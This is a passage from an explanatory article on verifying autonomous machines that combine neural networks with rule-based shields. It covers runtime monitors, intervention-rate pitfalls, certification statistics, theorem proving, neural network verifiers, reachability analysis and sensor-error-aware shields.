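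A single detection rate for damaged images would mean little, because the results varied widely. With mild random noise, the monitor for unusual images caught every error, but only because it rejected 99.8% of the images. With a medium frosted-glass blur, it caught about one error in six.

### Whether acting on an alarm helps

A correct alarm is useful only if something can still be done. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated robot arms that follow spoken-style instructions. They saved the complete state of the simulation at regular intervals, then returned to each saved state and tried different responses, producing 128,340 alternative continuations.

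In one main test, 66 of 481 runs failed. Only 14 of the 66 had any saved moment from which simply continuing had an estimated chance of success of at least 50%. Allowing a scripted recovery movement as well raised this number to 34. But with a deliberately weakened controller, the same movement reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87. Tests of a fallback's success rate must therefore use the controller and task it is meant for.

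They also calculated how many false alarms a monitor can afford if each alarm stops the robot and restarts the task. In simplified form, the break-even rate is

*f*\* = [ *p* / (1 − *p*) ] × ( *B* / *C* ),

where *p* is the share of runs that fail, *B* the average saving per failed run and *C* the cost of a false alarm. One monitor raised an alarm in 88% of the failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220, so it saved little time. With *p* = 13.7%, *B* = 0.079 and *C* = 1.24 (both in units of one restart), the break-even rate is 1.0% of successful runs. The team had set the monitor for 5% false alarms, and on new data it produced 7.25%, which made it more expensive than no monitor at all. Even a perfect detector that recognised every failure at the first step could afford only about 3%.

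Standard detection scores favoured the monitor in 61 of 75 comparisons across 15 combinations of monitor and test set, but none of the 15 showed clear evidence of a lower cost than never intervening. The scores were misleading partly because every failed run lasted until the time limit, so counting steps alone could separate failures from successes perfectly.

These robots lost only time when they failed. A car crash is far worse than an unnecessary stop, so the break-even rate is higher for cars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one trip in 100,000 would end in a crash without the monitor, the monitor prevents every crash, and preventing one is worth 1,000 needless stops. The monitor would then break even with false alarms on 1% of trips. The formula is still useful for cars, but the result depends heavily on how much worse the designer considers a crash than a needless stop.

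### Why a low intervention rate doesn't show safety

Companies often treat a falling intervention rate as a sign of progress. It may be one, but a monitor that misses more dangers also intervenes less. If *q* is the share of proposals that are unsafe, *m* the monitor's miss rate and *f* its false-alarm rate on safe proposals, then

intervention rate = *q*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *q*)*f*, and
unsafe actions carried out = *qm*.

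A monitor may intervene rarely because it misses unsafe proposals. Suppose two machines each make unsafe proposals in 1% of decisions, and their monitors raise no false alarms. The first monitor misses 1% of the unsafe proposals, so it intervenes in 0.99% of all decisions and lets an unsafe proposal through in 0.01%. The second misses 90% of them, so it intervenes in only 0.1% of decisions and lets an unsafe proposal through in 0.9%. The second monitor intervenes about a tenth as often but lets through 90 times as many unsafe proposals. Penalising interventions during training can also lower the intervention rate without removing the danger.

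Zhong and colleagues report several measures side by side for their combination of ranking and shield. They ran 600 simulated episodes of robot tasks for each configuration:

| Configuration | Actions the shield rejected | Human interventions | Collisions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither ranking nor shield | 0% | 21% | 18% | 54% |
| Ranking only | 0% | 16% | 9% | 59% |
| Shield only | 16% | 15% | 4% | 55% |
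| Random choice with shield | 15% | 29% | 7% | 31% |
| Ranking and shield | 14% | 12% | 3% | 62% |

The rate of human intervention and the shield's rejection rate are both poor guides to how often the robot collides. People had to intervene about equally often with ranking only and with the shield only, but the robot collided more than twice as often with ranking only. The shield's rejection rate was nearly the same for random choice and the full system, but their collision rates were 7% and 3%, respectively.

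The full system completed clearly more tasks than the shield alone. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that its lead over ranking alone, 62% against 59%, could be due to chance. The difference between collision rates of 3% and 4% could also be due to chance. The remaining collisions occurred even though every action the robot took from the ranked list had passed the shield. A shield can enforce only the rules it contains, and it relies on sensor data about obstacles.

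The team, who work for a robotics company, also measured whether the predicted collision probabilities were accurate. Training the model to make them accurate reduced the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies from 14 to 4 percentage points, and barely changed the model's ability to rank dangerous actions above safe ones. A model can rank actions well and still give probabilities that are far off, which matters when a designer sets a threshold such as "reject anything above 10% risk".

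### Turning measurements into a certificate

Someone also has to decide which measured values are good enough. EASA has supported work on this through the MLEAP research project. According to EASA's *First public deliverable for Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) research project*, the project's first report proposes a general framework for evaluating most of the machine-learning steps in the agency's development process. The next phase was to test the methods on examples from air traffic control, maintenance and airworthiness.

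In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose certifying a system in two separate stages. First, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability *δ* and the range of disturbances the system must tolerate, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer then tests the system against those requirements. Levy and Perl compare the first stage to setting a speed limit, which involves a judgement about how many accidents society will accept. It seems right to keep that judgement away from the developer, who has an interest in a lenient limit.

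For the second stage they use a statistical method called RoMA, which needs no access to the network's interior:

1. Take an input that the network classifies correctly, and create many randomly disturbed versions of it.
2. Record the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer for each version.
3. Check whether these values follow a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical transformation.
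4. Use the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would win.

gRoMA, an extension of RoMA, averages the results over many inputs and adds an error bound. On small collision-avoidance networks, where an exact count is possible, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the true values and took under 16 minutes instead of hours.

This accuracy is useful for common failures, but Levy and Perl's example, a camera system for emergency braking, has a target failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. They describe how certification would proceed but report no test results. Showing that the system meets the target would be difficult because a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies about six standard deviations out on a bell curve, where few or no samples fall. The estimate therefore depends on the curve being accurate far beyond the data. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

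The error bound, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality, is also very demanding. To keep the error below *t* with confidence 1 − *α*, it requires

*n* = ln(1/*α*) / (2*t*²)

inputs. For *t* = 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, that is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. At a million images a second, the test would take some 73,000 years. Counting failures directly would need only about 4.6 billion independent images without an error, but these would have to represent real driving.

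RoMA estimates the probability of failure per disturbed image, while the target is set per hour of operation. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, and a single misclassified image may or may not cause a crash. To convert the estimate into an hourly rate, the developer has to measure how often each disturbance occurs, how long it lasts and how many misclassified images in a row the rest of the system can tolerate.

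## How is the combined behaviour verified?

Once designers have measured the errors and delays in a machine, they can check whether its learned and rule-based parts together meet the specification. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan distinguish two ways to do this in *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Formal verification looks for a proof that a mathematical model of the system never fails, while falsification looks for an example of a failure. Either method can be inconclusive, because a system may be safe even if no proof is found, or unsafe even if no failure is found.

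Each method below covers more of the machine than the one before. Proofs about the rules alone can ignore the network, so its size doesn't matter. Simulation can include everything from the cameras to the brakes, but it proves nothing about cases nobody simulated.

### Proving the rules and ignoring the network

The simplest way to deal with a network that nobody understands is to assume it may output anything. If engineers can prove that the rules keep the machine safe even then, they can retrain the network without redoing the proof.

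The theorem prover KeYmaera X supports such proofs. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes its modelling language. A program in this language can contain differential equations for the motion and free choices for anything the designer doesn't know or doesn't want to fix. The formula [*α*]*P* means that *P* is true after every possible run of the program *α*.

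Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a car at position *x* with speed *v* that approaches a stop sign at position *m*. The car either brakes at a rate *b* or accelerates at a rate *A*, and makes a new choice at least every *ε* seconds. It may always brake, but may accelerate only if

2*b*(*m* − *x*) ≥ *v*² + (*A* + *b*)(*Aε*² + 2*εv*).

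This condition leaves enough room for *ε* seconds of acceleration followed by a full stop. At 20 metres a second, with *b* = 5 m/s² and *A* = 2 m/s², a car that decides once a second may accelerate only if the sign is at least 69.4 metres away. If it decides ten times a second, 42.8 metres is enough.

This model represents the network only as a free choice between the allowed actions. The proof uses the condition *v*² ≤ 2*b*(*m* − *x*), which means that the car can still stop before the sign. The engineer has to show that this condition is true at the start, that every allowed choice keeps it true, and that it implies *x* ≤ *m*. This is the same induction as for the safe set, but it covers all positive values of *b*, *A* and *ε* at once, so the same proof works for a car with different brakes once the new values are put in.

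KeYmaera X reduces the problem to formulas about real numbers. A computer can always decide these in principle, but the time needed can grow doubly exponentially as the formulas become more complicated. People often have to supply the key statement in the proof. Fulton and colleagues say a typical model of a car or quadcopter has 10 to 15 differential equations. The core of the prover has fewer than 2,000 lines of code, so people can check it thoroughly, although the prover normally also relies on outside software for the arithmetic.

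A proof about a model applies to a real machine only if the machine behaves like the model. ModelPlex, a part of KeYmaera X, turns the proved model into monitors that run on the machine. A controller monitor checks each proposed action before the machine carries it out, and a model monitor compares the measured motion with the equations. Platzer's example is a modelled ball that loses no speed when it hits the ground. The proof that it never rises above its starting height is correct, but a real ball loses speed and would violate the monitor at its first bounce. Another tool, VeriPhy, translates such monitors into machine code, and a chain of proofs links the code to the original model.

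Fulton and colleagues list three assumptions behind most of these proofs: the software has the correct positions of the relevant objects, at least to within a stated error; the designer knows every action that other road users might take; and the equations of motion are accurate enough to predict the effects of those actions. The first assumption is the hardest to meet with a learned perception system. In the stop-sign proof, *m* is given, but a real car has to find the sign in a camera image.

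### Checking every decision of a rule-based agent

Some rules govern discrete choices, such as whether to abandon a mission or switch to a backup fuel line. Model checking suits these rules better than differential equations do. A model checker explores every possible execution of a program and tests each one against the specification.

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) applies this to agents, meaning programs that choose actions based on explicit beliefs, goals and plans. The checker feeds the agent every combination of inputs that its program can receive, whether or not the combination is physically plausible. Ten yes-or-no inputs give 1,024 combinations for each decision. The team used the method on a search-and-rescue robot, satellites and a car's adaptive cruise control.

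The checker contains no model of the outside world, so Dennis and colleagues replace the specification "nothing bad ever happens" with "the agent never believes that something bad happens". They can then prove that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. The agent can satisfy this specification and still cause a crash if perception wrongly reports a clear road. The result is still useful where a program replaces a human pilot or operator, because it shows whether the program would make the expected decision given the same information.

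Model checkers can also run on the agent's actual code, which avoids mistakes in translating it into a model. This is typically much slower, and the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

### Verifying the network alone

If no rule checks a network's output during operation, engineers need a proof about the network itself. Suppose a network has two inputs, *a* between 0.5 and 1 and *b* between 0 and 0.5, and its output is a braking command:

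*y* = max(0, *a* − *b*) − max(0, *a* + *b* − 1).

Each "max" is a ReLU neuron, which is active when the expression inside is positive. The specification requires *y* ≥ 0. Testing can't prove that this holds for every input, because there are infinitely many.

Interval arithmetic tracks the lowest and highest value at each stage. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and the second's between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting the second neuron's highest output from the first's lowest gives *y* ≥ −0.5, which doesn't prove the specification. The bound is too low because those two extremes can't occur together. The first neuron outputs 0 only when *a* and *b* are both 0.5, and in that case the second neuron also outputs 0.

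Linear bounds keep track of how the neurons depend on the inputs. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how their tool encloses each neuron between two straight lines. Here *a* is never less than *b*, so the first neuron always outputs exactly *a* − *b*. The second never exceeds (*a* + *b* − 1)/2 + 0.25. Together these give

*y* ≥ 0.5*a* − 1.5*b* + 0.25,

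whose lowest value is −0.25. That is better, but still no proof.

Splitting on whether the second neuron is active gives two cases:

1. If *a* + *b* ≤ 1, the second neuron outputs 0, so *y* = *a* − *b*. This is at least 0 because *a* is at least 0.5 and *b* at most 0.5.
2. If *a* + *b* > 1, then *y* = (*a* − *b*) − (*a* + *b* − 1) = 1 − 2*b*. This is at least 0 because *b* is at most 0.5.

These cases cover every input, so *y* ≥ 0. A verifier can instead split the inputs. Dividing the square of possible inputs into four smaller squares improves the linear bound from −0.25 to −0.125, and each further halving of the worst square halves the shortfall, which never reaches zero in this example.

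With *n* neurons that may each be active or inactive, there are up to 2ⁿ cases, and verification is NP-hard in general. Verifiers avoid checking most cases individually because a single bound often settles many of them. α,β-CROWN, the tool Li and colleagues describe, can process tens of thousands of smaller input regions at once on a graphics processor.

### What network verifiers can handle in 2026

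α,β-CROWN came first among thirteen tools in this year's neural network verification competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that it settled 3,164 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote the code from people's instructions.

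The networks in the competition range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, but the difficulty of a problem depends at least as much on the range of inputs as on network size. Some of the problems for the largest network change only one pixel of an image. In a benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. The collision-avoidance networks have only about 13,000 parameters and five inputs, but their specifications cover large ranges of them, and the competition allows 116 seconds for each problem.

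Proving that a network is robust to small changes in an image still takes a lot of computation, even if the network was trained to make such proofs easier. One such network classified 83.5% of a set of small images correctly. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved for 66.0% of the images that changing each pixel by up to 2/255 of the brightness range could not alter the correct answer. It ran out of time after 1,000 seconds on another 6.6%, and on 14.3% when it was used on a wider version of the network.

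The verifiers can be wrong. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a required counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

The braking example also shows a subtler problem, caused by rounding. At *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5 the exact answer is 0. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, a computer that adds *a* and *b* before subtracting 1 gets about −10⁻¹⁶, which violates the specification. If it subtracts 1 from *b* first, it gets exactly 0. The competition now requires the inputs of a counterexample to meet the specification exactly, but doesn't penalise a tool if the outputs miss by 0.0001 or less. A designer can avoid the problem by proving a slightly stricter specification, with a margin larger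 than any rounding error.

A proof of this kind covers only the network's inputs and outputs. It can show that the braking command is never negative, but not that the car stops in time.

### Following the network and the physics together

To show that the car stops, a verifier has to alternate between the network and the equations of motion. It starts with a set of possible states, bounds the network's commands over that set, and then bounds the states those commands could lead to. Repeating this gives a reachable set for each moment, which contains the states the car could be in. The exact sets are usually impossible to compute, so the verifier uses larger sets that are guaranteed to contain them. If none of the larger sets includes an unsafe state, the car is safe for the period covered.

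The over-estimate tends to grow with time, because each step starts from the enlarged set that the previous one produced. Suppose a car is within 1 metre of the centre of its lane, and its network corrects half the deviation at every step:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *x*ₖ + *u*ₖ, with *u*ₖ = −0.5*x*ₖ.

After ten steps, the car is within a millimetre of the centre. But if a verifier bounds the network separately and records only that the correction lies between −0.5 and 0.5 metres, it loses the information that the correction always points towards the centre. It must then allow for a car that is 1 metre to the right and steers another half a metre to the right, so the range of possible positions grows to 1.5 metres on each side after one step and 58 metres after ten.

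Early tools combined networks with physics in roughly this way, by passing bounds on the network to a separate program. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, reports that these tools often produced large over-estimates. Linear bounds solve the lane example completely because they express the correction in terms of the deviation. But real networks and real physics aren't linear, so a small over-estimate remains at each step.

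The shape of the sets matters too. If a verifier stores only the range of each variable, its sets are boxes. When the motion rotates a square box by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around the result is 1.4 times as wide, although the true set hasn't grown. Ten such rotations, with a new box drawn after each, multiply the width by 32.

Splitting the starting set reduces the over-estimate, but the number of pieces grows very fast with the number of variables, as the number of grid cells does for a shield.

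Some recent tools can handle many variables over short periods. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) calculates the range of states that a simulated group of six quadrotors, with 72 state variables, could reach over 100 steps, or two seconds. On average, the position ranges were 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 sampled flights. Sampling misses some extreme flights, so the true over-estimate is probably smaller. But if the excess kept compounding at the same rate, the ranges would be about 23 times as wide as the sampled ones after 20 seconds. The paper also covers a robot arm with 40 state variables over one second, and notes that precision depends increasingly on the structure of the system and on splitting.

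Verifiers can also work backwards from the unsafe states to find the states that could lead to them, as Bak and Tran did for aircraft. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward and backward analysis, which improved performance in its tests. The most precise methods still scale poorly with the number of variables.

These proofs suit manoeuvres with a definite end, such as a landing or an emergency stop. For a machine that runs indefinitely, the engineer must show that the reachable set returns inside the starting set, or use a different kind of proof.

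### Training a network to act as a certificate

A safety certificate is a function that marks a set of states as safe for ever. Control barrier functions, which shields use, are one type. Engineers can train a neural network *V* as a certificate when they can't find a formula by hand. If *V*(*x*) ≤ 0 marks the certified states, two conditions must hold for every state *x*:

1. If *V*(*x*) ≤ 0, then *x* meets the specification now.
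2. If *V*(*x*) ≤ 0, then *V* is also at most 0 in the next state, when the fallback controller chooses the action.

The certified states then form an invariant set, so a verifier can show that the machine stays safe without tracing its path step by step. The verifier has to check the conditions only once, over one step, so the over-estimate doesn't build up, but the check must cover the whole range of states.

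Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, train such networks by repeatedly searching for states that break either condition and retraining on them. When the search finds no more violations, a solver either proves both conditions or returns a counterexample for further training. An older method searches by following gradients from a few starting points and can miss violations elsewhere. The new method uses decision trees to map whole regions of violations.

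The certificates have two hidden layers of 32 neurons. These are the averages over three training runs, with a limit of 150 minutes:

| System | State variables | Total time, older method | Total time, new method | Final solver check | Safe states certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 4 min | 2 min | 3 s | 97% |
| Wheeled robot avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 97 min | 21 min | 52 s | 95% |
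| Model racing car | 4 | no result | 29 min | 9 s | 62% |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 139 min | 33 min | 5 s | 45% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 133 min | 29 min | 70 s | 70% |

The last two columns refer to the new method. A state counts as safe if the fallback controller, starting from it, broke no constraint in 100 simulated steps. For the pole on a cart, the certificate leaves out more than half of these safe states, so a shield based on it would intervene in many situations where the fallback could still have recovered.

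Clement and colleagues then used the racing car's certificate as a shield. In five simulated runs with obstacles and a steering delay of 0.11 seconds, the car crashed every time with the ordinary controller, four times with the fallback and never with the shield. The shield overrode the controller in 58% of decisions on average. A physical model car with the shield also drove around six obstacles on an unfamiliar track.

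The certificate is supposed to prove the fallback safe from every certified state, so the fallback's four crashes need explaining. Either the car was outside the certified set or the simulation broke the model's assumptions. The model assumes, for instance, that the free space on each side of the car stays constant, which isn't true near an obstacle. The shield also brakes when the predicted state is outside the certified set, an action the proof doesn't cover. The solver checked a learned approximation of the car's motion under the fallback, so the guarantee holds only if that approximation matches the real motion exactly. Clement and colleagues suggest adding a margin for the approximation error. The driving results are encouraging, but five runs without a crash are statistically compatible with a crash rate as high as 45%.

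### Checking a certificate during operation

A machine visits only a small part of its possible states, so much of the work of checking a certificate everywhere is unnecessary. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) check the certificate while the machine runs, and only in the region the machine could soon reach. They tested this on a simulated satellite with six state variables that approaches another satellite.

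The verifier took 50 seconds to fully check the certificates in advance for a network with two layers of 8 neurons, and 253 seconds for one with four such layers. It gave no answer within two hours for a network with eight layers of 16 neurons. For one with sixteen layers, it found a violation in 6 seconds. Violations are typically quick to find because one counterexample is enough to refute a certificate, whereas a proof has to cover every state.

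The online monitor calculates which states the satellite could reach within a set time, whatever commands its controller gives within the thrusters' limits. If any of those states are unsafe, the monitor checks the certificate along the part of the safe set's boundary that the satellite could reach. If the certificate fails there, a fail-safe takes over. Looking up to 20 seconds ahead took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, within the control interval of 100 milliseconds.

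The guarantee holds only if each check finishes within one interval and looks ahead by the time the fail-safe needs plus two intervals. With 0.1-second intervals, a fail-safe that needs 5 seconds requires a look-ahead of 5.2 seconds. The published times are averages, so they don't show that every check would finish in time.

The monitor also raises more warnings when it looks further ahead. With the faulty sixteen-layer certificate, it raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when looking 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when looking 20 seconds ahead. A warning means that the certificate fails somewhere the satellite might go, not that a collision would follow. Henzinger and colleagues add that if the satellite is already close to the edge of the safe set, the fail-safe may be too late.

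Learned certificates of this kind can realistically handle up to six state variables at present. The certificate problems in the 2026 competition also have between two and six. Six variables are enough for many shields but far too few to describe a busy junction.

### Searching for failures in simulation

Simulation can cover a complete self-driving system, including its perception network, because it doesn't need equations for the parts. Random tests are inefficient when failures are rare, so engineers use the safety margin to guide the search. For adaptive cruise control, the search might work like this:

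1. Choose how the car in front speeds up and slows down over 20 seconds.
2. Simulate the drive and record its smallest safety margin, such as 12 metres.
3. Change the front car's behaviour in a way that seems likely to reduce the margin.
4. Repeat until the margin is negative, which is a failure, or the time runs out.

Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan call this robustness-guided falsification. Researchers have also used it on insulin pump controllers, including one that had already been through outpatient trials. The method gives engineers a concrete failure they can replay and fix. But it can settle on the worst drive of one kind and miss a different kind of failure.

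A search that deliberately looks for failures can't show how often they happen. Engineers can estimate that with importance sampling, which makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and then corrects for this. If *p*(*w*) is the real probability of conditions *w* and *q*(*w*) their probability in the simulator, each failure counts as *p*(*w*)/*q*(*w*) instead of 1:

estimated failure probability = (1/*n*) Σ *p*(*wᵢ*)/*q*(*wᵢ*), summed over the runs that fail.

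Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car in front brakes violently on one trip in 10,000, and engineers make this happen in half of their simulated trips. Each failure with violent braking then counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. If 100 out of 10,000 simulated trips fail, all of them with violent braking, the estimated failure rate is 2 per million trips. Ordinary simulation would produce one failure every 500,000 trips on average.

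However, a single failure in a trip without violent braking would make the estimate a hundred times higher, because it would count as about 2 instead of 1/5,000. Engineers therefore have to know which conditions are dangerous before they choose what to simulate more often. They also need realistic values for *p*(*w*) and a simulator whose images cause the perception network to make errors about as often as real images do.

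### Combining separate proofs with contracts

None of these methods can prove a whole self-driving car safe, but engineers can verify its parts separately and connect the results with contracts. A contract states what a part guarantees and what it assumes about the others. For the braking car with a learned planner and a shield, the contracts might be:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
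| Distance sensor | Weather within the operational design domain | Reads at most 3 metres too high | Measurements |
| Brakes | Road no more slippery than a wet one | Deliver at least 5 m/s² | Track tests |
| Learned planner | Nothing | Nothing about safety | None needed |
| Shield | The sensor and brake guarantees | Always leaves enough room to stop | Theorem proving |

The shield's assumptions match the guarantees of the sensor and the brakes, so the engineers can conclude that the car will stop before a stationary obstacle. The remaining assumptions describe the weather and the road, and belong in the operational design domain. If the sensor's supplier later raises the maximum error to 4 metres, the engineers have to recalculate the shield's limits but don't have to repeat the brake tests.

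Dennis and colleagues use the same approach to verify groups of agents. They check each agent separately with the model checker, then combine the results by logical deduction. This avoids exploring every combination of the agents' states, but as with Brorholt and colleagues' platoon, the reasoning mustn't be circular.

Contracts can include probabilities. If the sensor breaks its contract with a probability of at most 10⁻⁵ per hour and the brakes break theirs with a probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per hour, the conclusion about the car fails with a probability of at most the sum, 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. By Boole's inequality, this limit is valid even if both failures have the same cause. The sum is never smaller than its largest term, which in most hybrids will come from perception, and a more rigorous proof about the shield can't reduce that term.

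### Which method suits which design

The best method depends mainly on where the rules sit:

| Hybrid design | Main method | What still needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor with a simple fallback | Theorem proving for the switching rule and the fallback | Sensors, timing, model of the motion |
| Shield for a machine with up to about six state variables and no known formula for its safe set | Learned certificate with a solver | Difference between the learned and real motion |
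| Selector among planned trajectories | Theorem proving for each check, model checking for the choice between plans | Perception, behaviour of other road users |
| Network corrected to match a table | Comparison at every grid point, network verification between the points | Whether the table is right |
| Learned controller without a shield, for a short manoeuvre | Reachable sets for the network and physics together | Everything after the manoeuvre |

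For a selector, the model checker should include the case where every plan fails its check, since separate proofs about each check don't cover it. All five designs also need simulation of the complete system, because errors often arise where the parts meet, for instance when one program sends a distance in feet and another reads it as metres.

It makes sense to search for failures before attempting a proof. Li and colleagues build this order into α,β-CROWN, which first looks for a counterexample, then tries a quick bound, and splits the problem only if both are inconclusive. The same order works for a whole project, because finding a failure in an hour of simulation can save weeks of work on an impossible proof.

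## What happens when the rules rest on wrong assumptions?

The contracts for the braking car let engineers conclude that it will stop before a stationary obstacle, provided that the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² and the distance sensor reads at most 3 metres too high. Every guarantee for a hybrid has this form. If *A* stands for all the assumptions together, a worst-case proof shows that the system never breaks its specification while *A* is true, so

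P(violation) ≤ P(*A* is false).

The assumptions can be wrong about the machine's physics, its sensor readings or the rules themselves. Engineers can guard against each kind of error, but doing so usually makes the machine more cautious, sometimes too cautious to finish its task.

### Brakes that are weaker than the shield assumes

Stolz and colleagues tested what happens when a shield's physics goes out of date. Their simulated vehicle has to reach a goal among ten round obstacles, and its shield keeps the distance to each obstacle at or above the braking distance,

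*mv*² / (2*F*),

where *m* is the vehicle's mass, *v* its speed towards the obstacle and *F* its greatest braking force. They trained five versions of the neural network controller with the shield switched on, for two million steps each, at a mass of 1 and a braking force of 2 (in the simulator's units).

Then they changed the vehicle. They varied the braking and accelerating forces from 0.5 to 3.5 and the mass from 0.4 to 1.6, and ran each network for 100 episodes per setting under four conditions:

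| What the team updated | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Collisions, mainly with weak brakes or a heavy vehicle |
| The shield | No collisions at any setting |
| The shield, plus 200,000 more training steps for the network | No large change in many settings, but better performance with strong acceleration |
| The shield, plus complete retraining of the network | Much the same as with the shorter training |

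An outdated shield is dangerous because it can let a vehicle brake too late. If the real deceleration is a fraction *r* of the assumed one, a vehicle that starts full braking at the last permitted moment reaches the obstacle at √(1 − *r*) times its original speed. That is 71% of the original speed if the braking force is half what was assumed, and 61% if the mass is 1.6 instead of 1. If the real deceleration is higher than assumed, the vehicle only brakes earlier than it needs to.

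Updating the shield also affected performance. The shield intervened more often when the brakes were weak, because the braking distance was longer. Strong brakes gave the vehicle more freedom, and it reached its goal more often.

The intervention rate was a poor guide to how well the vehicle did its task. With a lower mass or stronger acceleration, the shield intervened more often, but the reward and the share of goals reached stayed about the same or improved. A team that watched only the intervention rate might have retrained networks that were working well. The median reward identified most of the settings where performance had fallen. Stolz and colleagues still recommend combining it with task-specific measures, because a network can earn a high reward in ways its designers didn't intend.

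The simulation had no noise. The team also expects retraining to matter more for complicated machines. The simulator gave the updated shield the exact new values, but in practice somebody has to know that the vehicle has changed. The team's method links the shield to the machine's other engineering models, so that a recorded change, such as a heavier battery, updates the shield automatically, though it can't respond to wear that nobody has measured.

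A monitor that compares the real motion with the model, as ModelPlex does, can detect some unrecorded changes. But it can detect weak brakes only when the car brakes. If the first hard stop in a week is an emergency, the monitor will detect the fault too late. The designer can instead assume weak brakes from the start, but then the car will drive more slowly on every dry day.

### When the planner and its checker share a blind spot

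A checker with a correct rule still fails if it uses the planner's list of detected objects and that list is missing a cyclist. A shared map can cause the same kind of common-cause failure if it still shows a lane as open after roadworks have closed it.

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) measured this effect with a learned monitor that reads the internal signals of the planner it checks. Across four planners, 10.6% to 20.7% of collisions involved an object that the planner had not detected. The monitor caught between 12.5% and 51.7% of these collisions, and for every planner this was a lower share than for collisions with detected objects. It could catch some of them because the internal signals contain traces of objects that the planner doesn't report. A rule-based checker that receives only the planner's final list of detected objects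 would not have those traces.

Shared failures don't always dominate. In one setting of *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), the driving software, including its safety monitors, fails at a rate of 0.001 when perception has missed the hazard and 10⁻⁶ when perception has detected it in time. Missed hazards then cause most of the failures only if perception misses more than about one hazard in 1,000. But the 0.001 rate is an assumption, and it implies that the software copes with 999 of every 1,000 hazards that perception misses. If the planner and the checker both depend on the missing detection, the failure rate after a miss could be close to 1. Missed hazards would then cause most of the failures if perception missed more than about one in a million.

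The obvious remedy is to give the checker its own perception system. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) runs several different perception models in parallel, excludes those whose outputs are inconsistent, and keeps a separate fallback perception path. But different models can disagree when nothing is wrong, which leads to needless interventions. They may also share gaps if they learned from the same data. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists shared data and shared internal representations as causes of such joint failures.

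The fallback needs perception too, since a car must find the hard shoulder before it can pull onto it. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) concludes that, in current designs, fail-safe actions are rarely analysed together with the perception they depend on. One method it covers places imaginary obstacles in the area the sensors can't see and plans around them. This works for a known blind spot, but not when the network fails to recognise a cyclist in plain view.

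### Shields that allow for sensor error

If the sensors can narrow the state down only to a set *X̂*, a shield can still guarantee safety by allowing only the actions that are safe in every state in the set:

allowed actions = ∩ *U*safe(*x*), taken over all *x* in *X̂*.

The braking example did this by replacing a measured distance of 50 metres with 47. *X̂* is much harder to find when the system uses a camera and a neural network.

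*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) uses a neural network verifier to calculate, while the machine runs, which states it could be in. The calculation starts from the current sensor reading and a limit on how far noise or deliberate tampering could have changed it. The verifier bounds every estimate the network could have produced from readings within that limit, and a safety filter adds the network's ordinary error to get the range of possible states. If the proposed action could lead outside the safe set from any of those states, the filter replaces it with the action whose worst-case outcome is best.

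They tested this on a simulated aircraft that taxis at 5 metres a second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centre line. It estimates its position from images of 8 by 16 pixels. Small, deliberate changes to the images led the unprotected aircraft off the runway, while the filter kept it on from the same starting point. Over a stretch of about 3 metres, some of the aircraft's possible positions were off the runway and therefore already unsafe. The filter responded with a full right turn, which was a safe direction from anywhere the aircraft could really have been. The team also sampled 100,000 paths consistent with the images, and all of them stayed on the runway. Each decision took about 0.03 seconds of the 0.1-second control period.

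The proof has three main conditions:

- The change to the sensor reading stays within the assumed limit.
- The network's ordinary error stays within a bound measured beforehand.
- Near the edge of the safe set, the same direction of control helps in every possible state.

The last condition fails if the aircraft could be near either edge of the runway, because no single steering command is then right for both. The proof also covers only machines that have one control input or that engineers can split into parts with one input each. The method requires computing the safe set in advance, so it suits machines with few state variables. It handles errors in the aircraft's estimate of its own position, but not a vehicle on the runway that the network fails to report.

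### What no checker can do

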